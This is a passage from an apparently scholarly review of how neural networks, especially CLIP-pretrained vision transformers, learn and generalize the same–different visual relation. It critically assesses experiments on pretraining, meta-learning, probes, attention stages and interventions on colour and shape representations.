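The same designs also succeeded on new objects when the objects were rotated only within the plane of the picture. Unlike a rotation in depth, which hides some parts and reveals others, a rotation within the plane keeps the same parts visible, so the network can compare the pictures without working out the object's three-dimensional form.

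Khazoum and colleagues started training with small rotations and gradually extended the range, but the networks still failed on new objects at large angles. Changing the training objective did not help either. A model that used separate stages to build a three-dimensional representation and to describe the object as a sequence of cubes scored 96 percent on new objects. In the team's virtual-reality experiments, people scored 91 percent when they could not turn the objects by hand.

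However, the Siamese networks trained on 2,048 pairs labeled only "same" or "different", while the staged model trained on tens of thousands of examples at each stage and was given the correct description of each object. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a Siamese network could learn the task from many more objects.

### Evidence from inside the networks

Most of these accounts of what a network learned are inferred from its answers, and the strongest come from experiments that change one thing at a time. For example, Tartaglini and colleagues found that their best network, a CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on closed curves, labelled every pair in the Lines set "same". They suspected that it ignored mirror reflection, so they made new test sets in which the "different" pairs were mirror images. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 77.1 percent on closed curves, from 97.7 to 51.6 on handwritten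 characters, and from 96.7 to 51.8 on photographs. The network now labelled nearly all pairs of characters and photographs "same". These results establish the behaviour well, but they don't show where in the network it arises. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that pretraining on flipped images may be responsible, but they did not test this.

The same network also labelled nearly every pair "same" in four more sets from Puebla and Bowers, including one of rectangles with slightly different proportions. Tartaglini and colleagues showed the network objects one at a time and measured how similar the resulting internal vectors were. Different objects in these sets had much more similar vectors than different closed curves did. They propose that the network learned from the curves a similarity threshold for answering "same", and that this threshold is too low for objects that all look alike.

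The strength of the network's answers partly supports this explanation. For rectangles, its average score for "same" was 3.82 on identical pairs and 3.45 on different ones, so it distinguished them somewhat even though it gave both the same label. For a set of connected squares, the scores were 3.73 and 3.76, so it could not tell the pairs apart. The Arrows set does not fit the explanation, because its objects were no more alike than those of other sets on which the network did well. Tartaglini and colleagues did not test whether changing the vectors would change the network's answers.

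Results from linear probes hint at a shortcut. Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes on the output of the CLIP transformer before any fine-tuning. A probe trained on closed curves was 81.9 percent correct on new curves, and one trained on handwritten characters was 94.4 percent correct on new characters. But the curve probe scored only 51.1 percent on characters, and the character probe scored 50.0 percent on curves. Shape is the only thing to compare in either set, so probes that read a general signal for "same shape" should have worked on both. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the probes used some other signal, but did not identify it. The signal may instead have been the same but shifted between the two sets, so that each probe gave one answer to almost everything in the other set.

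The best internal evidence for something like a subtraction template comes from Tong and Pehlevan, who found opposite weights in their PSVRT networks. Those networks were much simpler than the convolutional networks of Kim and colleagues, and it is uncertain whether the convolutional networks learned the same solution.

Attribution methods, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the answer, can reveal a shortcut more directly, but the network they reveal it in may not be the one being studied. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* describes a ResNet-50 that was 99.95 percent correct on a related task, deciding whether an image contains a closed outline. To test whether the task required following the whole outline, the researchers trained BagNet-33, a variant that can only use patches 33 pixels wide. It still reached almost 90 percent.

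BagNet-33's heatmaps showed that it recognized open outlines by a short line with a loose end. The distracting lines in the training images were all long, so a short line with a loose end could only belong to an open outline. When the researchers added distracting lines with short segments, which hid this cue, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well, which suggests that ResNet-50 did not depend on the cue.

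## Pretraining, training images and meta-learning as conditions for generalization

A network can classify all its training images correctly and still do no better than guessing on new objects. Tartaglini and colleagues found this with networks they trained from scratch on 6,400 images of closed curves. Networks that started from pretrained weights did much better, and one of them also succeeded on objects that look nothing like the curves.

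### Four kinds of object and three starting points

Tartaglini and colleagues built four sets of images. One contains "squiggles", random closed curves like those in SVRT but with lines three pixels thick. The other three contain handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects, respectively. Each set has 1,600 distinct objects: 1,200 for training, 300 for choosing the training settings and 100 for the final test. Each of these groups was used to make 6,400 images, half of them "same". Each image shows two objects, each 64 pixels wide, at random positions on a white square 224 pixels wide.

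The researchers compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. Each network started from random, ImageNet or CLIP weights. ImageNet pretraining, which teaches a network to name the category of a photograph, used 1.2 million photographs for the ResNet and 14 million for the transformer. They then trained all of a network's weights on one of the four sets, five times with different random seeds, and reported the median. The table shows the percentage correct on new squiggles after training on squiggles.

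| Starting weights | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.8 | 51.7 |
| ImageNet | 84.8 | 95.4 |
| CLIP | 97.7 | 99.6 |

Networks with random starting weights reached a training error of about zero, but their accuracy on new squiggles stayed at chance, so they had memorized the training images. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) had argued that convolutional networks rely on memorization and fail once the images vary too much to be memorized.

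These results don't show that pretraining is necessary. Messina and colleagues' ResNet learned similar curves without it, though from about 60 times as many images.

### Which training objects carry over

The harder test uses the other three kinds of object. The table gives the CLIP transformer's accuracy, in percent, without further training on the new kind.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs | Average of the other three |
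|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 72.6 |

The network generalized to all the other image types when trained on squiggles, but when trained on coloured shapes it generalized to photographs and stayed at chance on squiggles. Coloured shapes and photographs both have colour and texture, so a network can do well on both without comparing outlines, whereas squiggles and characters have only outlines to compare.

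Perfect transfer between coloured shapes and photographs is therefore weak evidence of an abstract relation. An experiment with squares of random visual noise supports this. After training on pairs of such squares, the CLIP transformer scored 97 percent on both coloured shapes and photographs, but 65 percent on characters and 50 percent on squiggles. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that it had learned to compare small regions, such as two adjacent pixels in the corner of each square. This would work for textured objects but not for squiggles, which are mostly empty space.

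Some of the failures in the table come from a badly placed threshold. AUC is the probability that a network gives a random matching pair a higher "same" score than a random mismatched pair, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. The character-trained network was only 55.3 percent accurate on squiggles, but its AUC was 0.93, which means its scores distinguished most matching pairs from mismatched ones but its threshold was in the wrong place. The network trained on coloured shapes had an AUC of 0.62, so its scores did little to distinguish them.

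The medians also don't show how much the results varied between runs. One of the five transformers trained on squiggles did substantially worse than the others on all three new kinds of object. All five started from the same pretrained weights, and according to Tartaglini and colleagues, only the order of the training images differed. The same happened in two of five runs with a CLIP ResNet trained on characters.

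The squiggle-trained transformer was also perfect or nearly so on seven of Puebla and Bowers's nine main test sets, even though the test objects vary in size and its training objects did not. It was trained on fewer images of the task than Puebla and Bowers's networks, which were trained on 28,000, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). The sets it failed on include the mirror images and near-identical rectangles described earlier.

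### What CLIP provides before fine-tuning

Tartaglini and colleagues trained the probes described earlier on the CLIP transformer before any fine-tuning, so the results also indicate how much of this ability comes from pretraining. When tested on new objects of the kind they were trained on, the probes for coloured shapes and photographs scored 99.9 and 100 percent, even higher than those for squiggles and characters. Probes on the CLIP ResNet scored lower, with 62.4 percent for squiggles and 85.6 percent for photographs.

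Among the transformer's probes, the one trained on coloured shapes scored 90.4 percent on photographs, and the one trained on photographs scored 70.6 percent on coloured shapes. No other probe exceeded 58.5 percent on a kind of image it wasn't trained on. The squiggle probe averaged 53.2 percent on the other three kinds, compared with 97.8 percent for the fully fine-tuned network. Before fine-tuning, CLIP therefore doesn't provide a "same" signal that a linear classifier can learn from squiggles and apply to the other kinds. Fine-tuning either creates such a signal or brings it to the output from an earlier layer, which these probes could not read.

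### Photorealistic scenes

In all four sets, two "same" objects are identical down to the pixel, so a network might succeed by matching pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore made 1,024 images of three-dimensional objects on a table, such as a mug and a rubber duck. The camera angle varied, one object could partly hide the other, and each object had its own random rotation, so two copies of the same object looked different.

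Without training on such scenes, the CLIP transformers had median accuracies of about 80 to 90 percent (the paper's conclusion says up to 95). They did only slightly better when both objects had the same rotation. The CLIP ResNets did not generalize reliably, which suggests they depended more on matching pixels.

The result rules out exact pixel matching in the transformers, but it is weaker evidence that they compare shapes. The test used only 16 objects, which differed in colour and texture as well as shape. Transformers trained on coloured shapes or photographs also did well on it, although they performed at chance on squiggles. A rough comparison of colour and texture may be enough for much of this test.

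### Architecture, pretraining data and captions

Tartaglini and colleagues offer several explanations for the success of the CLIP transformer. CLIP was trained on far more images than the ImageNet networks, and the images were more varied. Their captions may also contain phrases like "same" or "two of". Attention lets a transformer compare distant patches as early as its first layer.

They also tested two other ImageNet networks to separate the effect of architecture from that of size. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network about as large as ViT-B/16, and DeiT-S is a transformer about as large as ResNet-50. The table gives each network's average accuracy on the three kinds of object it did not train on, calculated from the paper's individual results. (The paper's own averages for ConvNeXt-B and DeiT-S are higher because they include the training kind.)

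| Starting weights and network | Trained on squiggles | Trained on characters | Trained on coloured shapes | Trained on photographs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 56.9 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Random, ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 56.4 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 53.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 60.4 |
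| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 83.9 | 88.9 | 76.7 | 67.6 | 79.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 97.8 | 82.0 | 68.5 | 72.6 | 80.2 |

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude from the ImageNet comparison that architecture matters more than size or the amount of pretraining data. The averages give this little support. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scores slightly higher than DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same 1.2 million photographs. With CLIP weights, the transformer is far better after training on squiggles, but the ResNet is better after training on characters or coloured shapes. The transformers' advantage is clearer on new objects of the same kind as those used in training and in the photorealistic scenes.

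An early experiment also counts against the simplest version of the attention hypothesis, in which a transformer succeeds by comparing patches directly. If that were right, aligning the objects with the patch grid should help. Tartaglini and colleagues trained ImageNet transformers on photographs of objects, either aligned with the grid or placed at random, and then tested them on coloured shapes. The transformer with 32-pixel patches scored 82.4 percent after training on aligned objects and 96.9 percent after training on randomly placed ones. Aligned pairs had only 36 possible arrangements, while randomly placed pairs had around 100 million, so the variety of positions probably mattered more than alignment.

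The gap between ImageNet and CLIP is much larger. ViT-B/16 trained on squiggles scores 61.3 percent with ImageNet pretraining and 97.8 percent with CLIP pretraining. But the two kinds of pretraining differ in the number of images, their variety and the use of captions, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the three. The researchers think the probe results support the caption hypothesis, but they probed only CLIP networks, so the results can't show whether a network pretrained without captions would have done worse.

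Some indirect evidence suggests that the number of pretraining images is not the whole explanation. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 were pretrained on about ten times as many images as ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, yet they transferred no better overall. The increase from 14 million to 400 million images could still matter. A direct test would be to pretrain the same architecture on the same images with and without captions.

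### Colour, texture and the number of distinct objects

The clearest evidence about training images comes from removing colour and texture while keeping the network and its pretraining the same. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained the CLIP transformer on coloured shapes, it scored 56.0 percent on handwritten characters. Its score rose to 63.5 percent with grayscale shapes and 93.3 percent with plain grey silhouettes. When the training objects were photographs, the colour, grayscale and silhouette versions gave 68.4, 70.6 and 92.7 percent.

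The effect also appears without CLIP pretraining. The ImageNet transformer scored 50.1 percent on characters after training on coloured shapes and 88.0 percent after training on silhouettes. This fits the bias toward colour and texture described earlier.

The gain is more striking because it came despite the silhouettes' disadvantage of having less variety. The coloured shapes use only 16 outlines, so removing colour and texture leaves just 16 distinct objects.

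However, removing colour and texture from the training images is not enough by itself. After training on silhouettes, the CLIP transformer still scored only 55.6 percent on squiggles. The CLIP ResNet did no better on characters after training on silhouettes (68.1 percent) than after training on coloured shapes (69.3 percent). Squiggles also lack colour and texture, but they were the best training set only for the CLIP transformer and the worst for the ImageNet ResNet.

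Tartaglini and colleagues also considered whether a training set works better when CLIP's representations of its objects are more similar before fine-tuning. Squiggles are the most similar of the four kinds, followed by characters, coloured shapes and photographs. This order roughly matches how well the CLIP transformer generalizes to other objects after training on each set. But squares of noise are even more similar than squiggles, and training on them transferred poorly.

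In a separate experiment they varied the number of distinct squiggles and the number of images independently. According to the paper, the ImageNet transformer needed at least 1,024 distinct squiggles and at least 25,600 images to generalize well to other kinds of object. (The caption calls the plotted values validation accuracies, so it is not entirely clear which test they come from.)

The main experiments used 1,200 distinct squiggles, which is enough by this standard, but only a quarter of the images. The ImageNet transformer could therefore probably exceed its 61.3 percent average with more images, and part of CLIP's advantage may be that it needs fewer examples. There is no reason to expect 1,024 to be a general threshold, because the number needed in Tong and Pehlevan's small networks depended heavily on how rich the learning was.

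### Meta-learning

Pretraining gives a network better starting weights. Meta-learning also aims for better starting weights, but does so by training the network on many small tasks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Max Gupta and colleagues applied model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) to small convolutional networks that had not been pretrained.

Ordinary training looks for weights φ that minimise the total error over all tasks t,

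Σₜ Lₜ(φ).

MAML instead looks for starting weights θ that minimise

Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ).

The gradient ∇Lₜ(θ) is the direction in which the error on task t rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step the network takes in the opposite direction. The weights after this update are φₜ, and MAML scores the starting weights θ by the error that remains on task t.

In Gupta and colleagues' study, each task is to make same–different judgements about one kind of shape. The network trains in episodes, each with 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled "support" images and three "query" images, all showing that kind of shape. A copy of the network takes a training step on the support images, and its error on the query images then determines how to change the original network's weights, θ.

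A short calculation shows what this rewards. Let g_s be the gradient on the support images and g_q the gradient on the query images. For a small step,

L_query(θ − αg_s) ≈ L_query(θ) − α(g_q · g_s).

The first term is the ordinary error. The second term lowers the total when the two gradients point in similar directions, that is, when learning from the support images also helps with the query images. Learning to compare two shapes would help with other images, whereas memorizing a support image would help little. Gupta and colleagues give essentially this explanation in words.

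But the images in one episode all show the same kind of shape, so a cue that works only for that kind would satisfy the second term too. The pressure to find a cue that works for every kind comes from summing the errors over all tasks, which ordinary training also does.

#### The same images under two kinds of training

Gupta and colleagues used ten kinds of shape, those of SVRT Problem 1 and the nine sets of Puebla and Bowers, with 1,000 episodes for each kind. That is about 10,000 images per kind if the four support sizes were equally common. For ordinary training, they pooled the same images. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

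After ordinary training, average accuracy was close to 50 percent at every depth, even on new images of the ten trained kinds. Accuracy was higher in a few cases, such as the two-layer network's 99 percent on the Scrambled set and 80 percent on Lines. With meta-learning, the two-layer network was at chance on most kinds. But accuracy rose sharply with depth, and the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten.

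Varied practice alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, because the ordinary networks saw exactly the same variety. But the two kinds of training differed in more than their objective:

- At test time, the meta-trained network first took a learning step on labelled support images. The ordinary network had no such help.
- The learning rate was 0.001 for ordinary training. Meta-learning used 0.01 for the step within an episode and 0.0001 for the starting weights.
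- Meta-learning handled one kind of shape at a time, while ordinary training drew on a mixed pool.

The ordinary networks may also have had poor settings. The paper gives a single learning rate for them and describes no search for a better one. Messina and colleagues succeeded with ordinary training from scratch on at least one of the ten kinds, though they used a deeper network and many more images of that kind.

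#### Leaving out one kind of shape

For the harder test, Gupta and colleagues meta-trained the six-layer network on nine kinds of shape and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every kind. Accuracy was about 95 percent or higher except on Arrows, Lines and Scrambled. It was lowest on Lines, though still consistently above chance. Puebla and Bowers had found the same three sets hardest for their much larger pretrained ResNets, which were at chance on Lines.

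This is an impressive result for such a small network, but the shapes were not entirely new to it, because it had just taken a training step on up to ten labelled examples of them. The CLIP transformer of Tartaglini and colleagues had no examples of the new kind. Some of the left-out kinds also closely resembled training shapes, as regular polygons resemble irregular ones.

The experiment also doesn't show that meta-learning leads to a more abstract solution than successful ordinary training would. The ordinary networks mostly failed on the kinds they had trained on, so meta-learning may only have made the task learnable. It would help to test an ordinary network that has learned the task after giving it the same labelled examples, and to test the meta-trained network without any.

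It is also unclear whether meta-learning would beat pretraining on unfamiliar shapes. *Understanding Gradient-Based Meta-Learning and Transfer Learning* cites image classification results suggesting that pretraining a network and retraining only its last layer may work better than MAML when new data differ from the training data. The CLIP probes apply that method to the same–different task, and they reached 81.9 percent on squiggles. They needed 6,400 labelled images, whereas the meta-trained network adapted to each new kind of shape with ten or fewer.

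## How vision transformers build object representations before comparing them

A CLIP transformer may generalize well because of how it represents the two objects, how it compares them, or both. Lepori and colleagues examined networks with different pretraining and found that several process an image in two stages. In the early layers, patches mostly exchange information with other patches of the same object, and the network represents each object's shape and colour separately. It then compares the objects in later layers.

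### Six networks and 256 objects

The 16 shapes and 16 colours give 256 possible objects. An image for the pairwise task shows two of them on a white background. An image for the yes/no matching task (RMTS) shows four, with one pair always in the top left corner. "Same" objects must match in both shape and colour, so comparing only colour is not enough. Matching pixels doesn't work either, because every pixel varies randomly around its object's average colour and two red squares never have the same pixel values.

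Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned six networks of the same basic design, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. One started from random weights, one from the CLIP pretraining described earlier, and one from the ImageNet pretraining. The other three, DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, had learned from photographs without labels or captions. DINO learns to give matching outputs for different crops of one photograph. Its successor, DINOv2, also learns to predict the features of hidden patches. MAE learns to reconstruct a photograph from a few visible patches.

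The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The networks were not trained on the photorealistic scenes, which resemble those of Tartaglini and colleagues.

| Starting weights | Pretraining images (millions) | Pairwise task | Matching task | Pairwise task, photorealistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
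| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| Random | none | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

The scores on the two main tasks come from new images of the same 256 objects, so they are weak evidence that the models learned an abstract relation. Only CLIP did better than guessing on the photorealistic scenes.

### Local and global attention

To measure how local or global each attention head is, Lepori and colleagues ran the networks on 500 "same" and 500 "different" images. For each object, they measured the share of its patches' attention that went to patches outside the object. A head's score for an image is the larger of the two objects' shares. If one object's patches direct 10 percent of their attention outside and the other's direct 30 percent, the score for that image is 0.3. The head's final score is the average over all images. Heads with scores near 0 are local,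 and those near 1 are global.

A global head doesn't necessarily compare anything, because attention from an object to the background also counts as global. The researchers therefore measured attention to the paired object, the other pair and the background separately, and plotted the strongest head in each layer.

In the CLIP network with 16-pixel patches, local heads dominate the first six layers. Counting from layer 0, attention within an object peaks at layer 3. Attention to the paired object rises gradually and peaks at layer 6 in the pairwise task and layer 5 in the matching task. In the matching task, attention between the two pairs peaks next, as one would expect if the network evaluated each pair and then compared the results. After layer 6, nearly all attention that leaves an object goes to background patches. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the network uses these patches to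 store intermediate results.

Individual heads show the same progression. In one layer 1 head, patches attend from left to right within each object. In a layer 5 head, all four patches of an object attend to one another, and in a layer 6 head they attend to the other object.

DINOv2 follows the same order less cleanly. In its matching task, apart from a spike in every kind of attention at layer 0, attention within objects peaks at layer 3, attention within pairs at layer 8, and attention between pairs in the last layer. The ImageNet network follows the order loosely. DINO and MAE mix local and global heads throughout, and the randomly initialized network has almost no local heads in the pairwise task.

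Lepori and colleagues think the amount of pretraining data may explain the difference, since the three networks that show the order had the most. But DINOv2 differs from DINO in its training objective as well as its data, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of data.

A network can reach high accuracy on familiar objects without the two stages. MAE lacks them but scores 93.4 percent on the matching task, above the ImageNet network, which loosely has them. Having the stages also doesn't guarantee generalization, because DINOv2 goes through similar ones on the photorealistic scenes and still performs at chance. Larger systems may have similar stages, since *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports an early object stage and a late relational stage in vision–language models.

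### Moving a colour from one object to another

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not what information it moves or whether the model's answer depends on that information. Lepori and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the parts of an object's state that hold its colour and its shape.

Suppose the base image shows a blue star and a red star, so the correct answer is "different". The source image also has the answer "different" and contains a red object. The intervention copies the colour part of the red object's state into the blue star's state. If the network then processes the star as red, its answer should change to "same". Neither copying the source's answer nor changing the star's shape along with its colour would produce this result. Other trials used two images with the answer "same" and turned a matching pair into a mismatched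 one.

The researchers fitted separate interventions for colour and shape in every layer, then tested them on new images. For objects that cover four patches, they shuffled the source patches during fitting, so the top right patch of one object might receive its colour from the bottom left patch of another. An intervention can then work only if each of the four patches carries the colour or shape of the whole object.

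In CLIP's early layers, the interventions worked for both shape and colour in both tasks. The network therefore holds the two properties in separate linear subspaces, and one can change without disturbing the other. DINOv2 gave similar results, but the other four networks separated the properties less well.

From layer 5 onward, success fell to chance or below, probably because the model has already read the colour and shape from the object's patches by then. This fits the attention results, in which attention between the paired objects peaks at layer 5 or 6. The failure is also reassuring about DAS, because it shows that the method doesn't find a working subspace at every layer. As with the equality networks, though, the patches in later layers may still hold the colour in a form that a linear method cannot exchange.

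The deeper layers are harder to interpret in the matching task, where the source image sometimes has the opposite answer to the base image. Copying the whole answer would succeed in about half of the trials, and Lepori and colleagues think this may be why success in those layers stays near 50 percent.

As a control, they copied the property from the wrong object in the source image. In the example, this might turn the blue star green, and the pair would still be "different". If information about the red object were spread across the whole source image, copying from the wrong object would work as well as copying from the right one. Instead, it did not raise success above chance, so the information is specific to each object. The control can still succeed by accident when the aim is to make a matching pair different, because almost any new colour will do that.

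### Disentanglement and accuracy

If a network represents shape and colour separately, it should handle a familiar shape in a colour that shape has never had before. To test this, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the six networks again on only 32 of the 256 shape–colour combinations, with each shape in two colours. They measured disentanglement by averaging the best success rate of the colour interventions with that of the shape interventions.

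In both tasks, more disentangled networks tended to be more accurate on seen combinations, unseen combinations, and entirely new shapes and colours. The table gives percent accuracy on seen and unseen combinations.

| Starting weights | Pairwise, seen | Pairwise, unseen | Matching, seen | Matching, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
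| ImageNet | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 92.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Random | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The matching task is more informative here. CLIP scores the same on unseen combinations as on seen ones, and DINOv2 scores less than two points lower, but the ImageNet and DINO networks score eight to ten points lower. In the pairwise task, four of the six networks have identical scores on seen and unseen combinations, to a tenth of a percent. That would be a surprising coincidence, and some of the figures may be copying errors.

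Completely new shapes and colours are harder in the matching task than in the pairwise task. A CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches, trained on the same 32 combinations, scored 86.2 percent on them in the matching task and 98.0 percent in the pairwise task.

The correlation alone is weak evidence that disentanglement causes generalization. It rests on six networks for the pairwise task and five for the matching task, where the researchers left out the randomly initialized network because it never learned the task. With five networks, a two-sided rank test is significant at the 5 percent level only if the ranking is perfect. In the pairwise task, the randomly initialized network is so far below the others that it could produce much of the trend by itself.

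The networks also differ in pretraining data and objectives, either of which could improve both disentanglement and accuracy. The disentanglement measure also depends partly on accuracy, since a network that often misjudges ordinary pairs will probably misjudge edited ones too. Lepori and colleagues add that the link with unseen combinations is not very surprising, because some of the images used to fit the interventions contained such combinations. A more convincing test would be to increase disentanglement in one network and see whether its accuracy improves. They also tried this, by adding terms to the training objective.

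### Which patches belong to one object

In the experiments with coloured shapes, the researchers chose which patches each object would occupy. In an ordinary photograph, a network has to work out for itself which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained networks represent this by training probes on pairs of patches from annotated photographs. Their best probe computes

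P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b).

Here x and y are the vectors of the two patches, W₁ and W₂ project them into a smaller space, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. A linear probe did worse. It can only add a score for one patch to a score for the other, whereas this probe multiplies their features and so can respond to a match.

*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people at judging whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object. The 72 students tested were right 90 percent of the time. For each network, the researchers trained a small classifier on the features of the two dotted patches, using about 30,000 other trials, and tested it on the students' 1,020 trials.

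The table shows the percentage correct in the two studies. Li and colleagues used the best layer of large transformers, and Adeli and colleagues used the last layer of medium-sized ones.

| Pretraining | Li and colleagues | Adeli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | not tested | 91.9 |
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| DINO | not tested | 76.5 |
| ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 70.6 to 72.2 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | not tested |
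| MAE | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Always answering "different" | 72.6 | 50 |

DINOv2 does well in both studies, but MAE and the ImageNet networks swap ranks, perhaps partly because of the choice of layer. Li and colleagues got their best result for the ImageNet network less than halfway through its layers, so results from its last layer may underestimate what it represents. Grouping doesn't predict success on the same–different task well. CLIP scores slightly below the ImageNet network on grouping but generalizes much better in the experiments with coloured shapes.

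In an image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, Li and colleagues found that the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. This loss of individual identity could matter for same–different judgements, because the network has to keep two identical objects distinct long enough to compare them.

There is some evidence that networks use the signal. When Li and colleagues shuffled its values among the patches at layer 18 of DINOv2, the overlap between predicted and true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent. However, the correlation between the signal and attention weights was only 0.16 to 0.20 in their examples, and they do not claim to have shown that grouping improves performance on other tasks.

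Adeli and colleagues also measured how much more similar patches were within an object than across its boundary. Across nine networks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well each network's features predicted people's reaction times. The sample is again small and several of the networks are related, but the researchers also intervened by training four ImageNet networks to reproduce DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches. Grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. Two of the four networks were convolutional, so this kind of object structure doesn't require a transformer.

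Other work suggests that object information is harder to extract than these scores imply. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* that DINOv2 and DINOv3 impose smooth or grid-like patterns on white noise. In photographs, the few directions that carry these patterns account for most of the variation between patches. As a result, a standard method that finds objects by grouping similar patches located an object in only 42.5 percent of one set of photographs with a DINOv3 network. Scaling down those directions raised this to 68.1 percent, so the object information was present but hard to read from raw similarity. The method used only the last layer's keys, the vectors that attention heads match against. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that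 DINO also holds object information in the other attention vectors and in earlier layers.

### Objects that fit the patch grid

Aligning objects with patches makes interventions easier, but it means the network has to do much less to find the objects. In the network with 32-pixel patches, each object fits into a single patch, so there are no patches to group. Lepori and colleagues found the same order of attention in this network, but its "within-object" attention is just a patch attending to itself. The early stage can therefore process an object's features without grouping patches.

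Objects that cover four patches are an easy case. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Singal (2026) used a probe like that of Li and colleagues. The probe recognized two patches as part of the same object 97.5 percent of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but 61.6 percent of the time when it covered 64 or more, mainly because the patches could be further apart. The probe was also about 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, which is a particular concern for a task in which half of the pairs are identical.

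The photorealistic scenes partly address these limits, since their objects are not aligned to the patch grid and can overlap. CLIP's attention peaked at the same layers in these scenes as with the coloured shapes. But Lepori and colleagues report only attention patterns and accuracy for the scenes, so the evidence that CLIP represents shape and colour in separate subspaces comes from small, flat objects on a white background.

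## How vision transformers compare objects and represent same and different

After a vision transformer represents each object's shape and colour in separate subspaces, it has to compare the two objects. A fully abstract comparison would work for any two vectors in the colour subspace, even vectors that no real colour produces. Lepori and colleagues found that the CLIP transformer's comparison works for mixtures of familiar colours and shapes but not for arbitrary vectors.

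### Comparing colours that don't exist

The test uses the subspaces located with DAS in each layer. Suppose an image shows a red star and a blue star, so the correct answer is "different". The researchers make up a new vector, write it into the colour subspace of both stars, and run the later layers. If those layers check whether the two colour vectors are equal, the answer should change to "same". In the reverse test, the researchers start with two identical objects and write a different made-up vector into the colour subspace of each, which should change the answer to "different". They ran the same tests on shape.

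They made the new vectors in four ways:

- Sums add the colour (or shape) vectors of two randomly chosen objects.
- Interpolations average the two vectors instead.
- Sampled vectors draw each coordinate separately from a normal distribution fitted to the values of that coordinate in real objects.
- Random vectors draw each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the real values look like.

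Sums worked best, followed by interpolations. Sampled vectors had limited success, and random vectors had none. The interventions were most effective in layers 2 and 3, before attention between the objects becomes strong. Most of the other networks gave similar results.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the comparison does not rely on memorized objects. A network that had stored a list of matching colours would have no entry for the sum of red and green. But the network might assign each new vector to the nearest familiar colour and then compare those colours. It would still pass much of the test, because two copies of one sum would be assigned the same colour and two different sums would usually be assigned different ones.

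One possible reason that sums do better than averages is that averaging, which halves the length of the sum, brings different colours closer together. If colour vectors are independent and equally variable, the typical distance between two averages is 1/√2 (about 0.71) times the distance between two real colours, while the distance between two sums is √2 (about 1.41) times as large. A network that answers "same" below some distance would therefore confuse two different averages more often than two different sums. This explanation applies only to trials where the correct answer is "different", so measuring success rates separately for "same" and "different" trials would test it.

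### A limited comparison or unnatural states

The failures with sampled and random vectors could mean the network learned to compare only vectors in a limited region. Sums and averages stay within the span of the familiar colour vectors, but sampled vectors usually leave it because drawing each coordinate separately destroys the correlations between coordinates. This would be the trained-subspace limit that *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* describes, since 16 colours may occupy only a small part of a subspace inside a large transformer.

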